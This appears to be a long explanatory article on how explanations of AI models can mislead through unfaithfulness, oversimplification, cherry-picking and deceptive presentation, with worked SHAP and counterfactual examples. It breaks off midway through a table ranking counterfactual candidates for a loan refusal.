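# Misleading explanations of AI models, and how developers should disclose their limits

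## What explanations of AI models are, and three ways they mislead

An explanation of an AI model is an account, made for people, of why the model produced a certain output or how it works in general. Researchers call the field that produces these explanations explainable AI, or XAI. Lenders in the United States must give reasons to the consumers they turn down. Doctors may see an explanation beside a predicted diagnosis, and AI companies publish explanations of their own systems. Explanations help people find errors, contest decisions and judge how far to trust a model, but they can also mislead, even when every statement in them is true.

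### Why a model's outputs need explaining

A model is a program that turns an input, such as a loan application, into an output, such as a score. For the models discussed here, developers choose the program's general form, and a training procedure then adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes the rules that connect inputs to outputs, and the numbers have no labels to show what each one does. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the developers of Claude, a family of models that write text, do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

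Checking the outputs for accuracy does not make up for this. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a model that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The model correctly sorted 94% of messages it had not been trained on, but the words that drove its answers were "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The model had learned a quirk of the archive, which no accuracy score computed on the same archive could reveal.

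A pattern can also be real and still dangerous to act on. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care first would have taken that treatment away from them.

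Some banks already let AI make decisions of this sort. The research firm FT Longitude surveyed 300 banking executives in mid-2026, with sponsorship from SAS and Microsoft. According to EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026), 10% said their banks already let AI make credit or risk decisions autonomously, and 76% expected this at scale within five years. Only 18% reported fully working governance processes for their models.

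### Five kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to one output. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, and the attribution shows sneezing and headache counting towards that prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it. A common method is SHAP, which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced. SHAP starts from a baseline, usually the model's average output, and divides the difference between baseline and actual output among the features:

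output = baseline + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Each φ is one feature's share. SHAP arrives at it by averaging the effect of adding that feature over many combinations of the others.

A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan.

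A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and presented as an explanation of it. LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, builds a surrogate for a single output. It makes many altered copies of the input, such as a message with some words deleted, and runs each through the original model. It then fits a short linear formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original input most heavily. The formula's weights are a feature attribution, so the two kinds of explanation overlap. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the original model.

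Descriptions of internal mechanisms are meant to report what happens inside the network. When Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, its researchers found internal activity representing Texas as an intermediate step before the answer, "Austin". They replaced that activity with the activity for California, and the answer became "Sacramento". A newer method, in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), turns the lists of numbers inside the model directly into text.

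Finally, a language model can write out its own reasoning. Developers call this text the chain of thought when the model writes it before answering. Users can also ask the model to explain its answer afterwards. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the standard school method of carrying the one. Anthropic found that the model's internal computation instead used two parallel paths, one that approximated the sum and another that worked out the last digit.

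Most of these explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the fact. Some researchers prefer models simple enough to understand without them.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two easily confused qualities of an explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it.

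Suppose a bank's model receives a loan applicant's income, debts, postcode and time of application, and refuses her almost entirely because of the postcode and the time. If the bank told her that her employment history was too short, she would probably believe it, since lenders do care about steady work. That explanation is plausible but unfaithful, because the model has no information about employment. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2026) gives the same example of unfaithfulness, in which an explanation cites employment stability to an applicant although the model does not use it. If the bank instead told her that she was refused because of her postcode and because she applied at two in the morning, the explanation would be faithful, but she might well take it for a mistake.

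She can't tell which letter to believe by reading them. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Showing that users perform better with explanations than without them doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its answer.

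*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that an explanation can be faithful even when the model's answer is wrong. Such an explanation is useful because it can expose the mistake, which a convincing but unfaithful explanation would hide.

Measuring faithfulness is harder than defining it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that every explanation is an approximation and so loses information, which makes faithfulness a matter of degree. Researchers have proposed many ways to score that degree, and the scores can conflict. Two common ones use the model's score s for the output under explanation:

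- sufficiency = s(full input) − s(only the features the explanation names), where lower is better;
- comprehensiveness = s(full input) − s(input without those features), where higher is better.

Suppose a model refuses any applicant who has high debts or is new to their job, and one applicant is both. Her refusal score is 0.9, and either fact alone would give the same score. An explanation of her refusal names only the debts. Sufficiency measures how much the score changes when the model is given only the named feature. Here it is 0, the ideal result, because the debts alone still give 0.9. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when the named feature is removed. It is also 0, the result a completely irrelevant feature would get, because her new job still gives 0.9. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega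 (2026) prove that these two measures, and a third, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that the choice of measure has to be justified by the setting. A developer's statement that an explanation was tested for faithfulness therefore means little unless the developer also says which test they used and why they chose it.

### Oversimplification, cherry-picking and deceptive presentation

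An explanation oversimplifies when it leaves out something that would have changed the reader's conclusion. Readable explanations have to omit some details, but an omission becomes a problem when it affects what the reader does next. For example, an applicant is refused on two grounds, but her letter mentions only her debts. She pays them off, applies again and is refused again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines refusals by explicit rule systems, which anyone can read in full, and finds that explanations can be faithful to the rules without showing people how to get a different result. The applicant needed a letter that gave both grounds, and seeing how the model worked inside would not have helped her.

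Explanations can also mislead when people apply them too broadly. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. Lipton warns that the map holds only for that image, and that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. Someone who takes an accurate map to show what the model looks for in general is therefore mistaken.

Cherry-picking means showing an explanation other than the one the stated selection rule would have chosen. This is possible because one output usually has several correct explanations. In an example from Martens and colleagues, a bank tells a woman that she would have got a loan if her income had been above $3,000, she had been in her job ten years longer and she had asked for $100,000 less. The bank doesn't tell her that she would also have got the loan had she been a man, though both statements are true of the model. *On the Definition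 and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) makes cherry-picking checkable by ranking all the feasible counterfactuals by a declared standard, such as the smallest change, with a fixed rule to settle ties. Any explanation that doesn't rank first is cherry-picked, whatever the motive for choosing it.

Deceptive presentation does require a motive. Someone builds or frames an explanation so that readers will miss how the model decides. The best-known form is fairwashing, which makes a model look fairer than it is. Martens and colleagues imagine a car maker that blames a self-driving car's crash on poor roads and human error and leaves out the car's delayed braking. Every statement in such an explanation may be correct. Because deceivers often mislead by choosing which facts to include and omit, their explanations can look exactly like honest ones that went wrong.

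Honest developers do make these mistakes. Approximate SHAP values can change with the random seed, the arbitrary number the software starts from. An analyst might run the method twice, get two different lists of important features and keep the one that makes sense to her. She has then selected for plausibility, though she would probably call it a sanity check. Training can also select for plausibility without anyone noticing. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions and a second learns to explain them by imitating explanations from human players. The second model's explanations may sound like a thoughtful player's without describing the first model's decisions.

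Even raw, accurate numbers can mislead. *Explainability Pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2021) describes a study in which people watched videos of three robots that behaved identically but explained themselves differently. One robot displayed only its internal ratings of the available actions, without labels. People with and without a background in AI trusted these numbers more than was warranted. Those with the background judged this robot more intelligent, though they understood it least, and many expected to be able to act on the numbers later. The study recorded impressions of videos, so it doesn't show how much people would have risked by relying on the numbers. The researchers had shown the numbers in good faith and did not expect this effect, so a developer's good intentions are weak evidence that an explanation is sound.

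### Who reads explanations, and what a false belief costs them

Wachter and colleagues say that people affected by a decision want an explanation to help them understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change next time. A misleading explanation can deprive them of all three. An applicant may spend a year fixing the wrong thing, or never bring a discrimination complaint she might have won.

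Explanations can lead professionals to act on a misunderstanding of a model or to give up on a useful one. A clinician may follow a diagnosis for reasons the model never used. Martens and colleagues describe a hypothetical judge who reads that the main factors in a reoffending prediction were unstable work, little community support and a criminal record, and rejects a plea agreement even though the model predicted a low risk. In another of their examples, a credit officer faced with SHAP values for twenty features gives up on a model that would have improved the bank's lending.

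Auditors misled by an explanation may approve a model that discriminates, and everyone who relies on the audit will then be wrong about the model too. Researchers and developers lose the chance to repair the model because, as Shanklin and colleagues note, an unfaithful explanation can hide the source of an error and misdirect the fix. If the newsgroup model's explanation had highlighted "church" and "God", nobody would have looked for "Posting".

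### Where the worry came from

In 2016, Lipton pointed out that researchers were calling models interpretable without agreeing on what the word meant. He distinguished transparency (a person can grasp how the model works) from post-hoc explanation (the model yields further useful information after the fact). He saw value in both, but warned that developers who tune explanations to satisfy people's subjective demands might, "deliberately or not", produce misleading but plausible ones.

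Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) compiled existing criticisms of AI explanations. They listed seven properties that make explanations bad, including being unfaithful, unstable or cherry-picked, and linked them to harms such as wrong decisions and manipulation. Their credit-scoring cases only illustrate these problems, and the 2026 journal version calls for studies of how often each one occurs and how severe it is. They don't want explanations abandoned, and there is evidence that explanations can help. Ribeiro and colleagues found that non-experts using LIME could pick the classifier that would do better in the real world. Readers currently have to judge an explanation's quality themselves, so Martens and colleagues want developers to disclose its risks to regulators in advance.

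A developer who takes on that burden can begin by asking what the explanation leaves out, since every explanation omits something, then how someone selected it and whether anyone manipulated it. The developer also has to compare claims about a model's internals with results from a network with random weights, because a method that finds equally convincing patterns there provides no evidence about the trained network. Plain-language descriptions of internal activity need to be checked against the activity itself. Before anyone relies on a summary of a language model's stated reasoning, the developer needs to check that reasoning against what produced the answer. Testing whether readers understand the explanation comes after these checks, because people can understand an explanation that is false. Legal duties and the written statement of limits come last, because a developer can disclose only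 the limits it has found.

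## Checking what an explanation leaves out

Whether an omission matters depends on the claim the explanation is meant to support, so a developer should write that claim down before testing anything. If the claim is about one case, for example that a loan applicant would have been approved with $14,000 in her account, one run of the model is enough to confirm it. To test a claim about similar cases, for example that applicants like her need about $10,000 more in savings, the developer needs many runs on people who differ from her slightly. To test a claim about the whole model, for example that its decisions depend mainly on savings, the developer needs runs across the full range of applicants.

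### Why a simpler explanation is wrong somewhere

Suppose a model refuses anyone with debts over $20,000, unless the applicant is under 25 and has a guarantor. "The model refuses people with debts over $20,000" is shorter and easier to remember, but it is false for applicants under 25 who have guarantors. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that any explanation simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. Rao treats an explanation as a function that takes the same inputs as the model and is meant to give the same outputs. A function's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. If an explanation matched the model on every input, the two would be the same function, so the same shortest program would compute both and the explanation would be no simpler than the model.

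The proof doesn't show which input that is. It could be a combination no applicant will ever have, such as a 19-year-old with forty years of employment, or the explanation could be wrong for a tenth of the bank's customers. "Simpler" here means simpler than the rule the network learned. That rule may fit on one page even if the network has billions of internal numbers, and then a one-page explanation could be exactly right.

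Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the requirement that the model performs well. Leaving aside some small terms, they prove that

prediction error + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ complexity of the task

The prediction error is the average of −log Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to the right output y for input x. The task's complexity is the average length of the shortest program that turns an input into the right output. When the task is complex, the two terms on the left can't both be small, so a good model of a hard task has no short explanation that is completely faithful. Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use and give up on complete faithfulness.

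That is sensible advice for systems that write text or draw images. But the theorem barely applies to a loan decision, because the output is a single yes or no, which a very short program can always produce. It also doesn't cover explanations that are only nearly faithful. Rao's proof does apply to loan decisions. Rao also shows that an explanation for a limited region of inputs can be much simpler than one for the whole model and still be accurate in that region. This is a good reason to explain decisions one at a time, provided the reader knows which inputs each explanation covers.

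### Three readings of a counterfactual

A counterfactual letter normally gives no such boundary. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refused applicant who is 32, earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank advises her to raise the balance to $14,000. She expects that an income of $55,000 would let her save $5,000 a year, so she plans to reapply at 34. But the bank tested its advice for a 32-year-old earning $50,000 and has not run the model for a 34-year-old earning $55,000.

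Her plan depends on the advice still holding after these changes. It will hold only if each feature has a range around the counterfactual within which the model approves everyone, and the ranges are wide enough to include her at 34. They can be narrow in places. Günther and colleagues trained a decision tree (a model that decides using a series of yes/no questions) on German credit data. For one applicant, the advice was to open a savings account and build it up to 100 Deutschmarks. The advice held only if the applicant did not also open a checking account, which someone already at the bank to open a savings account might well do.

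She probably also assumes that a larger increase would work at least as well, so that a balance of $16,000 would get her approved if $14,000 would. This requires monotonicity, meaning that raising her balance above the counterfactual value never takes her score back below the approval threshold. And she may assume that the same advice applies to people like her, such as applicants aged 30 to 35 who earn $45,000 to $55,000 and have less than $5,000 saved. That is true only if the model refuses all of them now and would approve each of them after the same $10,000 increase.

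These assumptions need checking, even though they sound reasonable. Günther and colleagues give an example in which they all fail for a random forest, a common kind of model that combines many decision trees. Going further in the recommended direction undid the result, and so did small changes in other features. The counterfactual was still correct, because the model did give the other answer at that one point.

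Anyone who can run the model can test all three. The developer raises the balance in steps and looks for a refusal, varies the other features over the values they might take before the applicant reapplies, and tries the recommended change on the applicant's nearest neighbours in the data. For a single decision tree, the developer can read off the safe ranges exactly. For other models, the developer usually has to sample points and can miss a narrow pocket of refusals.

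### Three readings of SHAP values

SHAP values are harder to read correctly, because they look like effects and are really shares of a total. Written out for a person x and a model f, the sum is

f(x) = φ₁(x) + φ₂(x) + … + φ_d(x) + E[f(X)]

where E[f(X)], the model's average output, is the baseline. The x in φ_j(x), the share of feature j, stands for all of the person's features. The SHAP value for age can therefore change when age stays the same and something else about the patient is different.

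In another example from Günther and colleagues, a doctor uses a model that predicts heart disease, and the SHAP value for a 43-year-old patient's age is −0.22. The doctor may take this to mean that other patients of about 43 have similar values, which is true only if the model is stable around this patient. The doctor can check this by plotting many patients' SHAP values for age against their ages. In one model, the values near 43 ranged from roughly −0.3 to −0.1. But the doctor may also draw other conclusions from the plot. If the value for a 53-year-old is zero, this patient's predicted risk would seem to be higher at 53, and if the points climb from left to right, predicted risk would seem to rise with age.

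Both conclusions require the model to be additive, meaning that its output is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. Günther and colleagues show a case where the points rise with age, but the model's prediction for the patient falls. Changing the age also changes the SHAP values of other features, such as whether exercise brings on chest pain, and the plot for age doesn't show those changes.

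A very small model with two features shows how far off the readings can be. Each feature is equally likely to be 1 (yes) or 0 (no), independently of the other. The model outputs 1 when the features differ and 0 when they match, so its average output is 0.5.

At (1,1), the output is 0. SHAP averages the effect of adding feature 1 before feature 2 and the effect of adding it after. If feature 1 is added first, the expected output stays at 0.5, because feature 2 is still equally likely to match or differ, so the effect is 0. If feature 2 is already known to be 1, adding feature 1 changes the expected output from 0.5 to 0, an effect of −0.5. The average is −0.25, and feature 2 gets the same value by symmetry. Adding both values to the starting expectation of 0.5 gives the output, 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. At (1,0), the output is 1, and each feature gets +0.25.

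At (1,1), flipping either feature moves the output by a full 1, from 0 to 1, but a reader of the SHAP values would conclude that each feature pulls the output down a little. At (1,0), flipping either feature moves the output from 1 to 0. Feature 1 has the same value in both cases, but its SHAP values have opposite signs. If its SHAP values for many cases were plotted against its value, they would average zero at both settings, and a trend line would be flat, as if the feature had no effect.

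A developer who looks at enough SHAP values can see signs that they leave something out. Günther and colleagues consider how much a feature's SHAP value varies among people who have the same value of that feature. If the variance is at most ε on average for each of the d features, an additive model can approximate the real one with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. In the small model, the variance is 0.25² = 0.0625 and d is 2, so the bound is 0.25. The best additive approximation of this model has that error, the same as guessing 0.5 for everyone.

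They also suggest a more direct test. For each of the patient's 50 nearest neighbours, they change only the age and record how the prediction changes. If the largest and smallest changes stay close to the trend in the SHAP plot, the doctor can read the plot as the effect of age on the model's predictions for patients like this one. If the changes vary widely, the plot doesn't support that reading. In either case, the plot describes the model and doesn't show whether growing older causes heart disease.

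### When an explanation carries no information about other cases

These tests all need access to the model, which the reader of an explanation seldom has. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) study what she can learn from the explanation alone in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. This paper, from the same group, first appeared in 2025 as *Informative post-hoc explanations only exist for simple functions*. The researchers assume she knows only what family the model belongs to, such as decision trees. Once she sees the decision in her case, she can rule out every tree that would have decided it differently. The explanation lets her also rule out every tree that would have been explained differently. They call the explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might predict for a random sample of other people.

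For sufficiently complex models, an explanation of the decision about one applicant doesn't show how the model treats others. If the family of possible models includes decision trees of any depth, one applicant's SHAP values are compatible with every possible set of decisions about any finite sample of other applicants. The same is true of ordinary counterfactuals and of gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Collecting more explanations, even a thousand, doesn't help.

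The proof for SHAP uses the fact that the applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with her. A deep enough tree can put each of the other applicants in a compartment so small that it contains no such input. Someone could then set all their decisions to anything without changing her SHAP values. A tree that asks at most K questions in a row has at most 2^K compartments, so it can't do this for an unlimited number of applicants. SHAP values therefore become informative again when the reader knows a limit on the tree's depth, or when they come with a measured region in which they stay stable. Additivity alone isn't enough, because each separate term can still fluctuate without limit.

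The result doesn't apply if the bank guarantees that its counterfactual is the smallest change that would reverse the decision, because the applicant then learns that every smaller change would have failed. Practical software searches for a small change but can't guarantee that it has found the smallest.

These proofs set a strict standard, since an explanation counts as informative only if it rules something out with certainty. An anchor is an explanation in the form of a rule, such as "99% of applicants with an income below $30,000 and debts above $10,000 get the same answer as you". Under the definition, this anchor is uninformative for trees of any depth, because any few applicants it covers could be among the 1%. Most readers would still reasonably find it useful. Günther and colleagues restrict their results to tabular data and leave conclusions that hold with high probability to later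 work. They don't think that explanations are useless, since a rough guide is often good enough for finding bugs. Their result is a problem for someone who has to act on the explanation and has no other information. That person needs either a limit on the model's complexity or the results of the stability tests, and only the developer can supply these.

### Fidelity overall and within groups

The usual evidence for a surrogate model is its fidelity, which can be high overall but low for a particular group. Suppose a bank compares a surrogate with its model on 10,000 applicants and the two disagree on 500, so fidelity is 95%. Suppose also that 400 of those disagreements fall in one group of 600 people, perhaps recent immigrants with short credit histories. The surrogate then matches the model for only 200 of the 600, or 33%, which is worse than random guessing between two possible outputs.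 For the other 9,400 applicants, fidelity is 99%.

| Applicants | Number | Disagreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 600 | 600 | 400 | 33% |
| Everyone else | 9,400 | 100 | 99% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

Overall fidelity is an average, and Rao points out that a good average does not rule out a bad worst case. Overall fidelity also depends on who applies. If the bank opens branches in a new city and the group grows from 6% of applicants to 20%, overall fidelity drops to 86%, although neither the model nor the surrogate has changed. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proves more generally that wherever a simplified explanation is systematically wrong about some region of the data, a modest shift of the population towards that region is enough to expose the error.

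A developer should therefore report fidelity for each group that matters to the decision, along with the number of people in it. A figure of 33% from 600 people is accurate to within about four percentage points, whereas the same figure from 12 people could be off by more than 25. The explanation may be least faithful for a group the developer didn't think of. The developer can look for such a group by marking whether the explanation agrees with the model in each case, then fitting a small decision tree to predict the mark. Any group found this way needs to be confirmed on fresh cases, because a search through many groups is likely to find some that look bad by chance.

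An explanation that reproduces a model's outputs perfectly may still not show how the model works, because two models can give the same outputs for different reasons. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to account for them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the available data. A surrogate like ProPublica's linear model could therefore imitate the scores by using race even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history. The scores could still be unfair in that case, but the pattern ProPublica found in them did not establish how COMPAS produced them.

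Explanations of images can have a similar gap. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They look essentially the same. The maps mark part of the picture but leave out what the network did with it. This suggests an easy way to test any such method, by using it to explain an answer the model didn't give. If the explanation barely changes, it can't be the reason for the model's actual answer.

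### Should high-stakes decisions use simpler models instead?

Rudin concludes that nobody should explain black boxes in high-stakes decisions at all. "Explanations must be wrong", Rudin writes, because a completely faithful one could replace the model. If an explanation model agrees with the original 90% of the time, then a tenth of the explanations are wrong. People who can't tell which tenth have no reason to trust any of them, or the model behind them. The alternative is a model that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules.

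Rudin argues that simple models need not be less accurate than complex ones, at least for tables of data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. Being able to read the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions by more than that difference. Similarly, a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. The simpler model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain an error.

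The evidence for Rudin's view is mixed. Li compared several models on a bank's records to predict which customers would leave. A sparse decision tree, which people can read, was 85.2% accurate. It beat two black-box neural networks (83.5% and 82.5%) but lost to the winning entry from a public competition (90.2%). A loss of five percentage points matters much more in some decisions than in others. Developers have to measure how much accuracy a readable model loses on each task, and they can't say a black box was necessary if they have never tried a readable model.

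Rudin's argument about the tenth of cases where the surrogate is wrong is weaker than it looks, because a bank can run both models on an applicant's case before it sends the letter. If they disagree, the bank knows that the surrogate's explanation doesn't hold for that applicant. The COMPAS problem is more serious, because the two models can give the same output for different reasons, and running both wouldn't reveal the difference.

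Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations are approximations but argue that they still have value. Human experts often can't describe how they reached a judgement either, yet people rely on their explanations. Scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when the system came with saliency maps. With the maps, they were better at following the system when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong.

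That benefit is real, and it may be what matters most to a radiologist. But it is evidence only that the maps help people catch errors, and Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example showed that an explanation can do that without being faithful. An applicant refused by a bank wants to know why it refused her rather than catch errors for it, so she needs a faithful explanation. Engineers can safely ignore air resistance because they know when it starts to matter. The comparison with science therefore supports using an approximate explanation only once someone has measured where it fails, and Hatherley and colleagues themselves list a 2022 finding that post-hoc explanations can be biased.

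Other critics would drop explanations and check the outputs. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that a second model built to explain a black box is either unfaithful to it or of unknown faithfulness, because if it were clearly faithful, the first model would no longer be a black box. They want experts to verify a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes. Verification is worth doing whatever one thinks of explanations, but it doesn't give the applicant reasons for a decision. Their argument also omits the ordinary case, in which an explanation is partly faithful and someone has measured how faithful it is.

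Rudin advises trying a readable model first and keeping the black box only if it is better by enough to matter. This is a good default for yes/no decisions based on a table of data. It helps much less with systems that write text, because nobody has a short set of rules that does the same job.

Unlike others, Li proposes producing a set of explanations instead of one. In a simulation, Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula, trained several accurate models on them and computed SHAP values for each model. The values differed, even on whether missed payments or credit use mattered more. Each set of values could be right about its own model, since different models may work differently. But Li uses "faithful" in an unusual sense, to mean matching the true patterns in the data rather than what a given model does, and by that standard the conflicting values can't all be right.

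Li's system uses a language model to write an explanation of the patterns in the training data, predict outcomes from that explanation, and study the mistakes to revise the instructions for writing the next one. The system repeats this process many times, with different instructions and a random fifth of the features hidden, to produce about 50 explanations. It breaks these into single claims, such as "a high balance raises the risk of leaving when the customer is new", then keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the explanations and merges them. On the bank's records, the system predicted 92.1% of outcomes correctly, better than the competition winner. On the simulated credit scores, its ranking of the features had a correlation of 0.97 with the true ranking, compared with 0.71 for SHAP.

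The merged result is itself a single explanation, so Li's theorem about shifting populations should apply to it. Li answers that independent explanations are wrong in different places, so the region where most of them are wrong shrinks as the set grows. This argument works if the errors are independent, but explanations that one language model writes from the same data may well miss the same things, and merging by majority can make this worse. Suppose a rule matters only for the 600 applicants in the earlier example, and ten of the 50 explanations mention it. The merged version drops the rule, so those applicants again get the wrong explanation. Publishing all 50 explanations, with the number that make each claim, would at least let readers see the rule.

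The method also can't help a bank explain a black box it already has, because Li's explanations guide a new predictor and don't describe an existing one. In that respect, Li is closer to Rudin than the title suggests. Both think a model can be accurate and readable, and both want the explanation to come before the prediction.

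## Choosing which explanations to show without cherry-picking

A bank that has measured what its explanations leave out still has to decide which one to send. Several explanations of the same refusal can pass every test so far but give the applicant quite different ideas of why the bank refused her.

### Why one decision has many explanations

Any change that would reverse a decision can serve as a counterfactual explanation, and there are usually many such changes. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) shows what eight counterfactual methods returned for one person whom a model refused credit. DiCE changed only the applicant's other investments, SEDC changed only whether the applicant had a bank account, and WIT changed all 14 features, including the applicant's sex. Each of these explanations was correct, since the model would have granted credit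 after the changes it described. By switching methods, the lender could have included any feature it wanted in the explanation.

Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, found the same on a much larger scale, using 12 methods on 40 datasets to generate more than 192,000 explanations. They concluded that someone who can choose among several counterfactuals can include features they want in the explanation and exclude ones they don't.

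Feature attributions disagree partly because the methods measure different things. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 24 said that the numbers from different methods, such as LIME's weights and SHAP's shares of a total, are not directly comparable. They instead compare which features rank highest, in what order, and whether each one counts for or against the outcome. By those measures, 21 of the 25 had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

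The researchers then ran six methods on four datasets. One of their measures is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

With k set to 5, the methods scored relatively well on this measure for a neural network that predicts COMPAS risk groups from seven features. But any two top-five lists from seven features must share at least three, and two random lists would score 0.71 on average, so a high score means little here. The full rankings agreed less. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, so features near the top of one tended to be near the bottom of the other. On a model that sorts news by topic, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME and SHAP agreed more on photographs, ranking the patches of an image in nearly the same order (a correlation of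 0.90).

Even one method can give different explanations of the same model's decision about the same person. To calculate a feature's contribution, SHAP fills in values for the features it leaves out, usually from a random sample of other people's records, so a new sample gives slightly different SHAP values. In an example from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), one run attributed a loan refusal mainly to the size of the loan, existing credit lines and the loan's duration, while another attributed it to savings, the checking account and credit history.

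Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times for each person, with 100 background records, a common setting. On a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, with one kind of neural network, the top feature differed in 43% of the pairs of runs. On two much smaller datasets it rarely changed. The SHAP values moved very little, even where the rankings changed. This can happen when several features have nearly equal values. A small margin of error on each value can therefore hide that the ranking is partly due to chance. Fixing the random seed produces the same list every time, but that list still depends on which seed was chosen. Averaging over many runs is better, because they all estimate the same quantity.

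Retraining the model can change the explanation too. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks in each setting, varying one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Networks with similar accuracy could give the same answer for an input but have different attributions. On tabular data, attributions generally agreed least when the starting weights varied. As with the different models in Li's simulation, these differences need not be errors, unlike noise in SHAP.

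### How people choose between them

When explanations conflict, people mostly choose by habit or taste. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. The most common reasons for their choices were the method's theory or the date of its paper (33%) and a better match with the participant's intuition (32%). Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven of them used rules of thumb, such as a favourite method, five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested measuring fidelity or something similar.

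Others have reasons to choose explanations deliberately. Goethals and colleagues list three ways to manipulate an explanation without changing the model or its data: switching to another explanation method, changing the method's settings, or rerunning a randomized method until it gives the desired result. DiCE lets users list the features that may appear in its explanations, so a lender can keep sex out of every counterfactual by leaving it off the list.

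Hiding discrimination is only one possible motive for cherry-picking explanations. In another hypothetical case, a rejected job applicant sees an advertisement for a Python course beside an explanation that she would have reached the next round with Python on her CV. A lender could also give small, practical suggestions to the customers it wants and tell the rest to raise their incomes enormously. All of these explanations could be true of the model.

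An engineer debugging her own company's model gains from seeing all the possible explanations, and so might an applicant who wants to know her options. Having many explanations becomes a problem when one side chooses which to show, the other sees only those, and their interests differ.

### Ranking the candidates

In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it does not rank first under the stated rule. In their worked example, a bank's model refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000, and the bank has five counterfactuals to choose from.

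| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| e2 | €30,000 | female | permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| e3 | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| e4 | €35,000 | male | temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| e5 | €30,000 | male | permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

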